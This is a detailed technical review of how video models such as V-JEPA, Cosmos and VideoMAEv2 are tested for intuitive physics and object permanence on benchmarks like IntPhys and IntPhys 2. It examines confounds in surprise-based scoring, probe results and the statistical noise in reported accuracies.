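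Dai and others built the benchmark X-VoE in 2023 to test whether models can explain events as well as predict them. For example, a ball that rolls behind a screen and comes straight back breaks no physical law if something solid stands there, so a model that infers the hidden obstacle should not be surprised. Each scenario comes in three settings, called predictive, hypothetical and explicative, which together test for this kind of inference. The experiment with two tall rabbits beside the screen tested infants for a similar ability. Dai and others also built a model for the benchmark. It learned without labels for what was hidden, but its design had separate stages for finding objects, filling in the states of hidden ones and predicting motion.

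### V-JEPA and its three benchmarks

Garrido and colleagues tested whether a video model, V-JEPA, could manage without masks, a list of objects or a physics engine. Its largest version was trained on about two million videos: ten-second clips of activities such as kayaking and ironing, shorter clips of people handling things, and 1.2 million online tutorials totalling about 15 years. It learned to fill in the features of hidden blocks in 16-frame clips covering up to three seconds, with each block hidden for the whole clip. It was therefore never trained to predict the future from the past, which the surprise test requires. Its training data also included no videos from the benchmarks.

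The researchers used three benchmarks. The development set of IntPhys has about 360 simulated videos that test object permanence, continuous motion and constant shape. GRASP has about 4,000 simulated videos on ten properties, including gravity and collisions. InfLevel-lab has about 4,000 videos of real objects on three properties. The table gives pairwise accuracies, where chance is 50%.

| Benchmark | Largest V-JEPA, all properties (95% confidence interval) | Smaller V-JEPA, object permanence | 20 untrained networks, object permanence |
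|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | 98% (95–99) | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| GRASP | 66% (64–68) | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| InfLevel-lab | 62% (60–63) | 72.1% | 52.5% |

The figures for object permanence come from a smaller version of V-JEPA trained only on the tutorials. They are averages over five training runs. On IntPhys, the runs had a standard deviation of 7.6 points, so two runs of the same model could easily differ by ten points.

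The untrained networks have the same architecture with random weights, so they can't have learned anything about objects. If they score above 50%, the two videos in a pair must differ in some way unrelated to physics. On IntPhys, where the simulator aligns the videos pixel by pixel, they score close to 50%. On GRASP, they score 54% for object permanence and 58% for support, the expectation that an object falls when nothing holds it up. For object permanence, the gap between trained and untrained networks is large on all three benchmarks (34, 17 and 20 points).

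The smaller V-JEPA also beat the untrained networks on continuity and shape in IntPhys, and on continuity, support, gravity and inertia in GRASP. It did not reliably beat them on colour constancy, solidity or collisions in GRASP. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the frame rate is too low to capture precise interactions and that collisions are rare in the training videos.

Two of the failures on InfLevel-lab involve hidden facts. In the tests of gravity and solidity, an introductory clip shows, for example, that a cup has no bottom or that a tube has a piece cut out of its back. The main event conceals this alteration, so only a model that retains information from the introduction can tell which outcome is possible. V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks. Its window covers only a few seconds and leaves out the introduction, so it had no way to tell which outcome was possible. When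 Garrido and colleagues relabelled the videos as if every cup had a bottom and every tube were whole, V-JEPA's scores rose, but so did those of the untrained networks. This suggests that the relabelled pairs can be told apart without any knowledge of physics, perhaps, for example, because the impossible video contains more movement.

The other models in the study did much worse than V-JEPA. VideoMAEv2 trains in a similar way but fills in missing pixels instead of features. Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro are multimodal language models, which accept video and answer in text. All three scored only slightly above untrained networks. In the later tests by Bordes and colleagues, VideoMAEv2 scored 59.4% on IntPhys and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 55.8%.

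The language models have no prediction error for video, so the researchers showed them both videos of a pair and asked which one broke the laws of physics. In 10–15% of cases, Gemini answered that both were plausible or otherwise didn't pick one, which counted as an error. Qwen2-VL usually gave each video a probability near one half. A low score can mean that the model missed the violation, or that it detected something but didn't express it in its answer, so the score isn't directly comparable with V-JEPA's.

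### How much video, how large a model, how long a context

V-JEPA can succeed on IntPhys without a huge collection of training video. Garrido and colleagues retrained the smaller model on random fractions of the tutorials, keeping the total amount of training fixed. Accuracy stayed above 70% on every IntPhys property even with 0.1% of the collection, which is 128 hours of unique video repeated about two thousand times. A model with 115 million parameters (adjustable weights), compared with more than 600 million in the largest, still scored over 85%.

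The kind of video seems to matter more. Training only on the short clips of people handling things left the model close to chance, even though that collection runs to 168 hours (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026, *V-JEPA 2.1*) and includes people covering and uncovering objects. Tutorials last six and a half minutes on average and show many more kinds of scene, but the study doesn't establish which difference is responsible. To train a model on what infants see, Su and others (2025) used 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* reports that this model did poorly on IntPhys 2, but so do models with far more training.

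The exact training task made less difference. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks during training lowered accuracy on IntPhys by only about five points, compared with twenty on ordinary video classification. Also hiding the last quarter of each clip, so that the network practised predicting the future, lowered IntPhys scores slightly.

For GRASP and InfLevel-lab, the researchers tried five context lengths for each property and reported the best result. Infants aren't told which property a test concerns, so the researchers also tried a single context length for all properties and benchmarks, which lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly. Context length hardly affected scores on IntPhys and InfLevel-lab, but it changed those on GRASP considerably, even for untrained networks.

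The single length that worked well was two frames, after which the model had to predict the remaining fourteen. If the object is in view during those two frames and then passes behind a screen, the model makes one forecast that covers the whole time the object is hidden. It is never given frames in which the object is already hidden and then required to predict that the object is still there. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model would struggle with this, and they say that the question needs further experiments. Their results support the claim that V-JEPA carries information across a short occlusion, but they don't show that it updates a representation of the object while the object is out of sight.

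### Why a visible jump is a different test

Some surprise tests don't hide anything. *LeWorldModel* introduces a small model, with 15 million parameters, for planning in simulated tasks such as pushing a block to a target. The model predicts the features of the next frame from the last few frames and the simulated agent's action. In its surprise test, an object in full view suddenly jumps to a random place or changes colour, and the researchers conclude that the model reliably detects physically implausible events.

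A model can pass the jump test without remembering anything hidden, because the block is visible in the frame before the jump and that frame is part of the model's input. A predictor that only expected the next frame to resemble the last one would also make a large error when the block appeared on the other side of the table. The test is still useful to someone who wants a planner to detect that something has gone wrong, but it measures surprise at visible movement.

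*No Gaussian Required* (2026) reports a similar test on two versions of this type of model, in the block-pushing task and in one where a robot arm moves a cube. Impossible transitions raised the error to between ten and a thousand times its normal level on nearly every clip. The size of that ratio is a poor measure of a model's quality, because any disturbance produces an enormous ratio when the model's normal error is tiny.

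The private test set of IntPhys, with 3,600 videos for each property, allows a comparison of visible and hidden violations within one benchmark. The table shows error rates when each video is judged on its own by its maximum surprise. Chance is again 50%.

| | Object permanence: visible / hidden | Shape: visible / hidden | Continuity: visible / hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest V-JEPA | 8% / 28% | 12% / 30% | 8% / 44% |
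| Smaller V-JEPA | 26% / 48% | 30% / 48% | 26% / 49% |
| People | 18% / 30% | 22% / 30% | 28% / 47% |

The smaller model detects many violations that happen in plain view but almost none that happen behind a screen. Its average score on a benchmark that mixed the two could still be respectable because of the visible ones alone. The largest model detects hidden violations about as well as people do, and visible ones better. When an object jumps from one path to another behind a screen, both the largest model and people perform close to chance.

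Results are very different when videos are compared within matched sets. By average surprise, the largest V-JEPA made errors on 0.6% of hidden violations of object permanence, 0.2% of those involving continuity and none of those involving shape. The smaller model stayed below 4% on all three. These rates are lower than the development scores suggest. The benchmark's scoring rule may explain part of this, since it adds up the scores for the impossible videos and for the possible videos in each set of four before comparing the totals, which evens out chance differences. A 2020 model by Riochet and others that worked from object masks made errors on 19% of hidden violations of object permanence and 47% of hidden violations of continuity.

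A model can't beat 50% on these matched sets by scoring beginnings and endings separately, so the sets provide the best evidence that a video model trained without a built-in representation of objects retains some information about an object while it is hidden.

### Longer hiding and moving cameras

Bordes and colleagues designed IntPhys 2 because V-JEPA had nearly solved the original IntPhys. Every event in IntPhys 2 involves occlusion, so models can't raise their average score by detecting visible violations. The objects also stay hidden for longer than in IntPhys, GRASP or InfLevel-lab.

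They also wanted the hiding to look natural, because they thought the rising walls in the first benchmark had caused some of people's errors. In five of the eight object permanence tasks, the camera's movement hides the object. The camera points into a container, turns away and comes back, or travels behind a barrier and out again. When the camera is fixed, a rotating cup, a rising hot-air balloon or a sheet of fabric hides the object. The main set has 1,012 videos of about ten seconds each, across 253 scenes. A held-out set with private answers has another 344 videos.

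Three people rated each video from 1 for completely implausible to 4 for very plausible, after watching ten ordinary examples. Their majority verdict was right 96.4% of the time on the main set, and 99% or more on object permanence. No model came near this:

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
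| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

V-JEPA 2 is a successor to V-JEPA that learned from over a million hours of internet video. Its 57.5% is 291 of the 506 pairs in the main set, which would be convincingly above chance if it came from a single run. But the researchers ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. They ran the held-out set only once, with the settings that had worked best before. On that set, V-JEPA 2 got 97 of 172 pairs right. If the pairs were independent, random guessing would do at least as well about one time in eighteen.

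The table makes the predictive models look better than they should next to people and Gemini, because the predictive models were scored on matched pairs, while people and Gemini judged one video at a time. On single videos, the predictive models stayed close to chance.

Scores for object permanence alone are somewhat better. The original V-JEPA ordered 46 of 68 pairs correctly with a moving camera and 33 of 52 with a fixed one, beating V-JEPA 2 on both. Each model again used its best settings, and Bordes and colleagues warn against relying on such small subsets. Still, the pattern agrees with the earlier finding that V-JEPA is relatively good at detecting that something has vanished.

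The drop from 98% could have several causes, since IntPhys 2 differs from its predecessor in scenery, camera movement and how long objects stay hidden. Realistic scenery doesn't seem to be the main cause. Both V-JEPA models scored lower on the benchmark's easy subset, which has plain floors and brightly coloured shapes, than on its hard subset, which has cluttered backgrounds and everyday objects. The easy subset has only about fifty pairs, so the difference may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that plain scenes help, and a fixed camera doesn't help either.

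Memory is a more likely cause, because a longer occlusion is harder to fit into a window of about 16 frames. Bordes and colleagues also consider the stricter memory requirement a notable reason for the drop. A direct test would vary only how long the object is hidden.

### Is predicting features the key?

Because V-JEPA outperformed VideoMAEv2, Garrido and colleagues concluded that predicting in a learned feature space is what matters for intuitive physics. They reason that pixels contain a lot of unpredictable detail, such as the exact texture of moving leaves, which an encoder trained together with the predictor can leave out.

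Cosmos, a video generator with four billion parameters, complicates this. It predicts video tokens, which are units of a compressed code. The code comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses video and then rebuilds it. Bordes and colleagues class Cosmos with the pixel predictors because the code exists to recover the picture. Yet Cosmos scored 85.4% on IntPhys, within two points of V-JEPA 2 and 26 points above VideoMAEv2. The gap between the two feature predictors, V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, is about six times as large as the gap between V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos.

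A defender of the original conclusion could reply that Cosmos predicts compressed video rather than raw pixels. Compression also discards fine detail, so Cosmos may get part of the same benefit as V-JEPA. But then the important step would be avoiding raw pixels, by any method, and it would no longer matter that V-JEPA's encoder and predictor learn together.

Cosmos also differs from VideoMAEv2 in size, training data and task, since it is trained directly to predict the future. Any of these differences could explain its higher score. The comparison between V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 has the same weakness, because the two models were trained on different videos. One clear point in favour of feature prediction is that it works on a small scale. V-JEPA models with a few hundred million parameters, or trained on a few days of video, still do well on IntPhys, and these studies include no comparable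 results for a Cosmos model of that size.

So feature prediction is enough for a high score on IntPhys, but the Cosmos result makes it hard to argue that it is necessary. Garrido and colleagues did not rule out that pixel predictors could acquire intuitive physics. On IntPhys 2, Cosmos fell to chance while V-JEPA 2 kept a small lead, but that lead is too uncertain to settle the question. Settling it would require comparing two models with the same architecture, size and training videos that differ only in what they predict.

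### Results from 2026

Two studies from 2026 revisit IntPhys 2 using probes. A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's internal features to see what information can be read from them. A linear probe, the simplest kind, uses only a weighted sum of the features. A probe can pick up information that has little effect on the model's own prediction error, so the probe's accuracy is not a surprise score.

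Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, trained linear probes to tell possible from impossible videos and tested them on scenes left out of the training. Probes using a larger version of V-JEPA 2 were right 57.9% of the time (95% interval 54.2% to 61.8%). Probes using VideoMAEv2 were right 49.2% of the time, and probes using simple statistics of colour and frame-to-frame change were right exactly 50% of the time. These figures include copies of the videos with altered colours or brightness. On the original videos alone, V-JEPA 2 reached 54.8%, and its lead over the simple statistics was no longer reliable. The 57.9% is close to the surprise-based 57.5%, but the two figures measure different things and come from models of different sizes.

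Mur-Labadia and colleagues released V-JEPA 2.1, which has up to two billion parameters, in March 2026. Earlier versions were trained to predict only the hidden patches, and their features described local detail poorly. The new version is also trained to reproduce the features of visible patches, which greatly improves its estimates of depth and its ability to outline objects. When it was used to make a robot arm grasp a cup, with ten attempts per setting, the success rate rose from 60% to between 70% and 80%.

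Better features for visible things did not bring an advantage on IntPhys 2 in the probes that *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports. The most powerful of its three probes, which can weigh different moments of the video against one another, gave these scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 78.4% |
| VideoMAE | 76.5% |
| V-JEPA | 66.7% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 62.7% |
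| V-JEPA 2.1 | 60.8% |
| LTX-Video, a video generator | 43.1% |

These percentages can't be compared with the 57.5% because the measure is evidently stricter than pairwise accuracy. With a single frame as input, several scores fall below 20%, whereas guessing on a balanced choice between possible and impossible would give 50%. All the scores are also multiples of 1/51, which suggests that the test used 51 scenes, about a fifth of the 253. If so, V-JEPA 2.1 trails V-JEPA 2 by nine scenes, and V-JEPA 2 leads VideoMAE by one.

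VideoMAE learned by filling in pixels, so its second place is some evidence against the view that only feature prediction captures this kind of information. The order of the models also depends heavily on the probe. With linear probes, V-JEPA and LTX-Video score highest, and V-JEPA 2 drops to 41.2%, below VideoMAEv2. Hristov and colleagues also used linear probes but found V-JEPA 2 ahead of VideoMAEv2. Until the two studies can be reconciled, neither is a sound basis for ranking the models.

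Shuffling the frames lowered V-JEPA 2's score by about 24 points with the most powerful probe but did not lower V-JEPA 2.1's. A probe can detect a vanished object without knowing the order of the frames, because the object appears in some clear views of a place and is missing from others, whatever their order. V-JEPA 2.1's score may therefore come entirely from comparing separate views, without using the order of events.

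The IntPhys 2 scores given here for multimodal language models date from mid-2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 55.6%, though its score varied with the wording of the question and the number of frames. Newer models have since replaced that generation, so these scores don't show how well current models do.

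## Could simpler cues produce the same scores?

High pairwise accuracy does not explain why the impossible video in a pair produced the larger error. That video might contain movement that is harder to predict, or it might differ from the possible one in a part of the frame unrelated to the hidden object. When the two errors are close, tiny rendering differences could determine which is larger. A flaw in how the videos were made could also leave a cue that marks the impossible ones. Researchers have a separate control for each of these explanations.

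### Visible motion

If a model's error mainly follows movement, the video with the less predictable movement gets the higher score, whether or not it is possible. V-JEPA's error follows movement to some extent. Bordes and colleagues plotted the error over time for a simple scene in which a ball passes out of sight. It fell while only the object that would hide the ball was moving and rose when the ball came into view and sped up.

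To separate the effect of movement from that of impossibility, an experimenter needs a movement that is possible in one setting and impossible in another. Hristov and colleagues built such a test with Kubric, a program that simulates and renders scenes. A ball drops towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Stopping is possible only on the platform, and falling further is possible only through the opening. The researchers rendered 256 versions of these four cases, each with three colour treatments, and gave V-JEPA 2 the first 12 of 48 frames.

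In both settings, the model's average error was larger when the ball stopped. The model therefore seemed to detect the impossible event over the opening, but over the platform its error was larger for the possible event. With a single error threshold, which the researchers set on separate scenes, it classified 80.7% of the clips correctly over the opening and 27.1% over the platform, for an average of 53.9%. The threshold also marked about 69% of the possible clips as impossible, including every clip in which the ball landed on the platform and stayed there. Researchers who tested only the opening could have reported a score of about 80% and concluded that the model had learned that balls don't stop in midair.

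The platform is visible, so this experiment tests solidity rather than memory for hidden things. But it shows that a high score on one half of a balanced design can come entirely from the kind of movement in the video.

More movement doesn't always mean more error, since the ball that stops moves less than the one that falls. In a separate experiment with 192 videos of colliding and sliding objects, Hristov and colleagues replaced each 16-frame window with a single frame repeated 16 times. The frozen versions produced a larger average error than the originals. Repeating a frame also removes the history the model normally uses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of motion. Still, researchers evidently can't correct a surprise score by subtracting a fixed amount for movement, so they need to match the movement in the possible and impossible videos.

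*Probing Where Surprise Happens*, by Yanbin Xu and Ming Bo Cai, includes an IntPhys example in which movement may have led models to the wrong answer. At the place where the violation became visible, three of four models made a larger error on the possible video than on the impossible one. Xu and Cai suggest, but haven't tested, that the extra error came from a moving object that appeared only in the possible video. This explanation would make sense if the impossible video showed a ball rolling behind a screen and not coming out, because an empty floor is easier to predict than a rolling ball.

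This bias cancels out in the balanced four-video sets of IntPhys, so visible motion can't explain V-JEPA's 98% there. Visible motion could still hide a weak response to the violation and make a model look worse than it is.

### Irrelevant parts of the frame

A video model produces an error for every patch of every frame, and the usual score is the average of these errors. A hidden object that fails to return may affect only a few patches, so errors in unrelated parts of the scene, such as the sky, could determine which of two videos scores higher.

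Xu and Cai measured the error only where and when a violation becomes visible. They defined the onset of the violation as the first frame in which the relevant object appears differently in the possible and impossible videos, and found it by comparing object masks. From that frame on, the violation region consists of the pixels where the two masks differ. If a ball should have reappeared but didn't, for example, the region is the ball's outline in the possible video. IntPhys 2 lacks suitable masks, so they made their own with segmentation software. V-JEPA divides each frame into a 14-by-14 grid of patches and handles frames two at a time, so they marked every patch that overlapped the region in either frame of a pair.

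They then computed the impossible video's error minus the possible video's error in three ways: over everything the model predicted, over the whole frame during the violation, and over the marked patches alone. A positive difference counts as correct. If the marked patches make up a share $q$ of all the predicted patches, the overall difference is

$$S_{\text{global}} = q\,S_{\text{local}} + (1-q)\,S_{\text{rest}}$$

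where $S_{\text{local}}$ and $S_{\text{rest}}$ are the average differences inside and outside the marked region. With $q$ at 5%, the difference inside the region has to be more than 19 times as large as an opposing difference outside it to determine the sign. In one of their examples, the local difference was +0.0691 and the global one −0.0169, so the average hid a correct response. In another, the local difference was −0.0318 and the global one +0.0007, so the model got credit for a pair that it had wrong at the violation itself.

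To find out how often this happens, they used Physical Concepts, the benchmark that Piloto and others released with PLATO. The model was a small V-JEPA partway through training on BabyView, a collection of about 868 hours of video from cameras worn by young children. It had completed 10,000 of 83,250 training steps. The 150 pairs divide as follows:

| | Correct at the violation | Wrong at the violation |
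|---|---|---|
| **Correct over the whole frame** | 47 | 19 |
| **Wrong over the whole frame** | 24 | 60 |

The two scores disagree on 43 of the 150 pairs (28.7%). But the model got only 66 pairs (44%) right by the global score and 71 (47%) by the local one, while guessing would give 75, so it hadn't learned the task by either measure. The table therefore shows that the two scores can disagree, but it can't show that a successful model owes its success to the background.

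Agreement between the scores isn't a sign of understanding either. It was about 89% before training, fell to 59% after 12,000 steps and returned to 89% at the end, when accuracy on Physical Concepts was still near 50%. Xu and Cai also report that, for the pairs both scores got right, the local difference grew during training. Selecting those pairs leaves only positive differences, so the average would grow even if training just made the model's positive and negative differences larger.

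The results for individual models are more informative. The V-JEPA model trained on SAYCam, the head-camera video from three young children, scored about 80% on continuity in Physical Concepts when surprise was measured over the whole frame, but 54% when it was measured only where the violation occurs. Most of its apparent success therefore came from elsewhere in the picture. The score of the largest original V-JEPA, trained on two million videos, rose from about 68% over the whole frame to 73% at the violation. If the benchmark's five principles have equal numbers of pairs, each of these percentages is based on about 30 pairs, so the five-point rise is one or two pairs and the 26-point fall is about eight.

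When Xu and Cai restricted the measurement to the violation, both models with large training sets still scored relatively high on pairs in which an object changes its properties. All four models scored below 50% on pairs about inertia, with or without this restriction.

Differences outside the marked region can also be relevant. The masks leave out the object's shadow, for instance, and the network passes information between patches, so the object can affect the features of neighbouring patches. The local score covers only the patches where one video shows an object and the other shows background, which may be fewer than one in ten in a typical scene. If objects are harder to predict than background, the difference biases the local score more than the global one.

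Colour can also affect a model's error, though it has nothing to do with physics. Hristov and colleagues tested the model from *LeWorldModel* and two others that predict the results of actions, and found that colour changes raised the error even though the simulated objects behaved the same way. In their videos of colliding objects, shifting the colours or darkening the picture throughout a clip lowered V-JEPA 2's error. If a benchmark's possible and impossible videos differed in overall colour, the difference could therefore bias the scores in either direction.

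### What averaging can hide

In 24 of the 150 pairs, the score averaged over the whole frame was wrong even though the error at the violation was in the right direction. Averaging may therefore cause a surprise test to underestimate a model as well as overestimate it.

The difference is larger for Cosmos, the video generator that predicts a compressed code. Its 85% on IntPhys comes from comparing the predicted and actual codes. When Bordes and colleagues turned the predicted codes back into pictures and compared pixels, it scored no better than chance. The predictions contained enough information to order the videos in most pairs correctly, but the pixel comparison obscured it, presumably because it also measured fine detail unrelated to the violation.

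This complicates the comparison between V-JEPA and models that fill in pixels. A low score for such a model could mean either that it doesn't predict the hidden object or that pixel distance is a poor measure of whether it does.

Infant researchers have met the same problem. Xu and Cai cite a 2016 eye-tracking study by Yeung and others, in which looking at particular regions revealed a sensitivity to unexpected events that total looking time did not. They also cite a 2012 study by Sirois and Jackson that measured infants' pupil size from moment to moment during an object permanence test and found changes that an average over the trial would have hidden.

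### Rendering noise and luck

When two videos produce almost equal errors, a passing cloud or a compression artifact can decide which one scores higher. If such details decide most pairs, accuracy should stay near 50% and shift when a researcher changes a setting unrelated to physics.

Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, set out to study training data, but their results are most useful as evidence about noise. Infants learn about objects from far less video than V-JEPA 2 received, so the researchers asked whether the kind of video matters more than the amount. They trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, whose recordings come from children between 6 and 32 months old who wore a camera for about two hours a week. They then compared it with other models on the 506 pairs in the main set of IntPhys 2:

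| Model | Training video | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50% |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Online tutorials, 128 hours | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |

Guessing on 506 independent pairs would give scores around 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. None of the differences in the table is clearly larger than luck would produce, especially since Su and colleagues tried several context lengths and kept the best. They conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough for a model to learn intuitive physics. The scores fit that conclusion, but they would also fit if the measurement failed for every model on this benchmark. When all the models score near chance, the test can't show whether one training set is better than another. Training on the 128 hours of tutorials was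 enough for scores above 70% on the original IntPhys. Su and colleagues also note that SAYCam contains much less than a child sees, and nothing about how the child moves or acts.

Su and colleagues then plotted surprise frame by frame for two pairs of videos, one that all the V-JEPA models ordered correctly and one that they all got wrong. In both pairs, every model's curves for the possible and impossible videos were nearly the same. The researchers warn that accuracy based on average surprise is therefore highly sensitive to noise.

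Similar curves alone don't prove that noise decides the result. On the original IntPhys, the average gap for object permanence was tiny, but it had the right sign in nearly every pair, which random noise wouldn't produce. On IntPhys 2, the gaps are small and their signs are close to random, so noise is a much greater concern there.

Researchers can measure the noise directly using the repeated renderings in IntPhys 2's debug set, which has 60 videos of five simple scenes with a fixed camera and brightly coloured objects.

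Bordes and colleagues examined one of these scenes with V-JEPA. They gave the model up to 20 frames of context, skipping frames so that the context reached back almost 200 frames, and had it predict the next two. The model's error differed slightly between repeated recordings, but much less than it changed with events in the video, such as the ball's arrival, which they take as a sign that the model is fairly robust to rendering noise. But when the ball should have reappeared, the error was no larger for the impossible videos than for the possible ones, so this scene showed no violation effect that noise could have hidden. They suspect that the model can't use information from so far back. Changing the length of the context or the prediction made no difference.

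The analysis covers only one scene and relies on comparing curves by eye. A stronger version would calculate the variation between recordings and compare it with the effect of the violation for each of the five scenes.

Multimodal language models seem less robust. Bordes and colleagues counted such a model as correct on the debug set only if it was right on all three recordings of the same video. They report that imperceptible differences can change the answers considerably.

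Other irrelevant choices also change the scores enough to matter. When Bordes and colleagues scored models on IntPhys 2 with an earlier procedure, V-JEPA got 53.0% and VideoMAEv2 got 54.9%. With their own procedure, both got 53.8%. Most of the reported scores are also the best of about a dozen runs. If a model guessed on all 506 pairs, the best of twelve independent runs would average about 53.6%. Repeated runs of one model aren't independent, so picking the best run inflates the scores by less than this, but chance is enough to explain scores of 53.8%.

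The best settings for those two models support the same reading. Both scored highest with windows of 16 frames at six frames per second, which cover less than three seconds. Bordes and colleagues point out that such short windows make most IntPhys 2 videos impossible to solve. Any correct answers on those videos come from luck or from a cue other than memory.

V-JEPA 2's score of 57.5% is harder to attribute to chance. It is more than three standard deviations above 50%, so even the best of twelve runs of random guessing would rarely reach it. The highest-scoring run used windows of 48 frames, about eight seconds, which is long enough to span many of the occlusions. But Su and colleagues got only 52% from V-JEPA 2 on the same pairs. The choice of window may explain the difference, but noise remains a possible explanation until someone replicates the higher score with settings chosen in advance.

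Probe scores are noisy too. One version of *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* trains each probe three times. On IntPhys 2, its most powerful probe scores 73.9% with VideoMAE and 66.0% with V-JEPA 2, reversing their order in the previous section. V-JEPA 2's score has a standard deviation of 11.8 points across the three runs. Scoring is also strict because a scene counts as correct only if both possible videos get higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. Random scores would achieve this one time in six.

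### Flaws in the stimuli

The impossible videos might also differ from the possible ones because of how they were made. If an experimenter splices two recordings together to make an object disappear, the join may leave a jump in brightness. A model that reacts to the jump will appear to know about object permanence.

One way to check for simpler cues is to test untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues' untrained networks scored close to 50% on IntPhys, but not on all of GRASP and InfLevel-lab. Xu and Cai also took a measurement on IntPhys that covered only the violation, and their network scored about 50% on it before training.

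The control with untrained networks can miss some simpler cues, because training can make a network sensitive to cues that random weights ignore. For example, a trained network might learn to predict smooth motion and then react to any abrupt change. The balanced design of IntPhys is a better safeguard against such cues.

Question-answering benchmarks have a similar problem, because a model can often guess the answer from the wording or a single frame. *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) collects about 55,000 multiple-choice questions from nine sources, including benchmarks from infant research. Each video is paired with a nearly identical one that has the same question but the opposite answer. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

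With two options per question, random guessing gets both answers in a pair right 25% of the time. A model that ignores the video gives the same answer twice and scores zero. People scored 92.9%, and the best open model at the time scored 40.2%. If a model's two answers were independent, 40.2% would correspond to getting about 63% of single questions right, which would look much better on an ordinary benchmark. The models were from 2025 and answered in words, so the result doesn't measure surprise or what current models can do. But the same scoring rule could be used in tests of surprise and with newer models, to remove the credit a model would otherwise get for a fixed preference.

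The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that minimal pairs stop a model from relying on the look of a scene. It also recommends testing with single frames and shuffled frames to check whether a task needs the video at all. Minimal pairs still need these checks, because a pair rules out only the cues that its two videos share. If the impossible video always contains slightly more movement than its partner, a model can get every pair right by detecting movement.

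*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* uses 4,943 of these pairs, nearly all from InfLevel and GRASP, to train and test probes that judge whether an event is plausible. The most powerful probe classified both videos correctly in 95.0% of test pairs with V-JEPA's features and in 83.0% with LTX-Video's. V-JEPA's surprise scores were only 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, so its features may contain knowledge that its prediction error doesn't reflect. But the probe trained on almost 3,000 pairs from a small number of scene types. A cue that marks the impossible video throughout a scene type would have helped in both training and test, even though no event appeared in both.

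### Which explanations remain for which results

The controls apply to particular results, so an explanation can fail for one benchmark and survive for another.

| Result | Visible motion | Irrelevant parts of the frame | Noise | Flaws in the stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest V-JEPA on IntPhys, 98% of pairs | Excluded by the balanced sets | Excluded by the balanced sets | Excluded | Largely excluded by exact matching and untrained networks |
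| Largest V-JEPA on GRASP and InfLevel-lab, 66% and 62% | Possible | Possible | Excluded by the number of videos | Part of the score, since some untrained networks beat chance |
| V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys 2, 57.5% | Unlikely, given the balanced sets | Unlikely, given the balanced sets | Possible | Unlikely |
| SAYCam-trained V-JEPA on continuity in Physical Concepts, about 80% | Possible | Probably the main cause | Possible in part | Possible |
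| V-JEPA 2 on the ball over the opening, 80.7% | The likely cause, since the order reverses on the platform | Unlikely | Excluded | Unlikely |

The balanced sets protect only comparisons based on average error, not judgements of single videos against a threshold. Those judgements went badly wrong in the experiment with the platform and the opening.

These controls still leave one simple explanation for V-JEPA's score on IntPhys: the model may only be comparing the views before and after the screen.

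## What does a video predictor still hold once an object is out of sight?

A model can compare the views before and after a screen without predicting anything while the screen is up, so experimenters have to examine its prediction for the hidden place while the object is out of sight. Garrido and colleagues suspected that a video model would have difficulty predicting a ball after it went out of view, but they left the question open. Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested this on V-JEPA 2 in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*. In their main test, the model's predictions stop favouring a hidden moving ball after about a quarter of a second, although its encoder keeps information about the contents of a closed box for much longer.

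### Two futures for one scene

Xie and Alanwar render simple scenes in which a ball rolls along a straight row at constant speed while up to four rectangles drift above it. At a chosen moment, the ball either keeps rolling or vanishes. The two versions are identical until then, and afterwards differ only in the band of the picture where the ball rolls.

From the moment the versions diverge, the experimenters hide the ball by deleting the band from the encoder's input, not by covering the ball with a screen. The encoder receives about half a second of the rolling ball, then nearly four seconds of everything except the band. The predictor then fills in features for the missing band. The encoder also processes both complete versions of the scene, one with the ball and one without, which gives two sets of reference features. Both networks are frozen at their released weights.

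A scene counts as "present" if the prediction is closer to the reference with the ball. V-JEPA 2 handles frames in pairs, so there is one such decision every 0.27 seconds, based only on the patches around where the ball should be at that time. Each percentage is the share of 60 scenes that count as present, not a probability that the model assigns. With 60 scenes, a value near 50% has a margin of about 13 points either way.

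A decision hides how close the call was, so Xie and Alanwar also compute a signed distance:

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{present}} \rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1}$$

Here $\hat{z}$ is the prediction, and $z_{\text{present}}$ and $z_{\text{absent}}$ are the reference features with and without the ball. The value is +1 if the prediction equals $z_{\text{present}}$, −1 if it equals $z_{\text{absent}}$, and 0 if it is equally far from both.

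Suppose the references are 100 units apart, and the prediction is 120 units from "absent" and 118.6 from "present". Then $e$ is (120 − 118.6)/100 = +0.014, and the scene counts as present. If the distance to "present" grows to 123, $e$ becomes −0.03 and the scene counts as absent, although the prediction has hardly changed. Both distances exceed 100 because the prediction also contains errors in many features unrelated to the ball.

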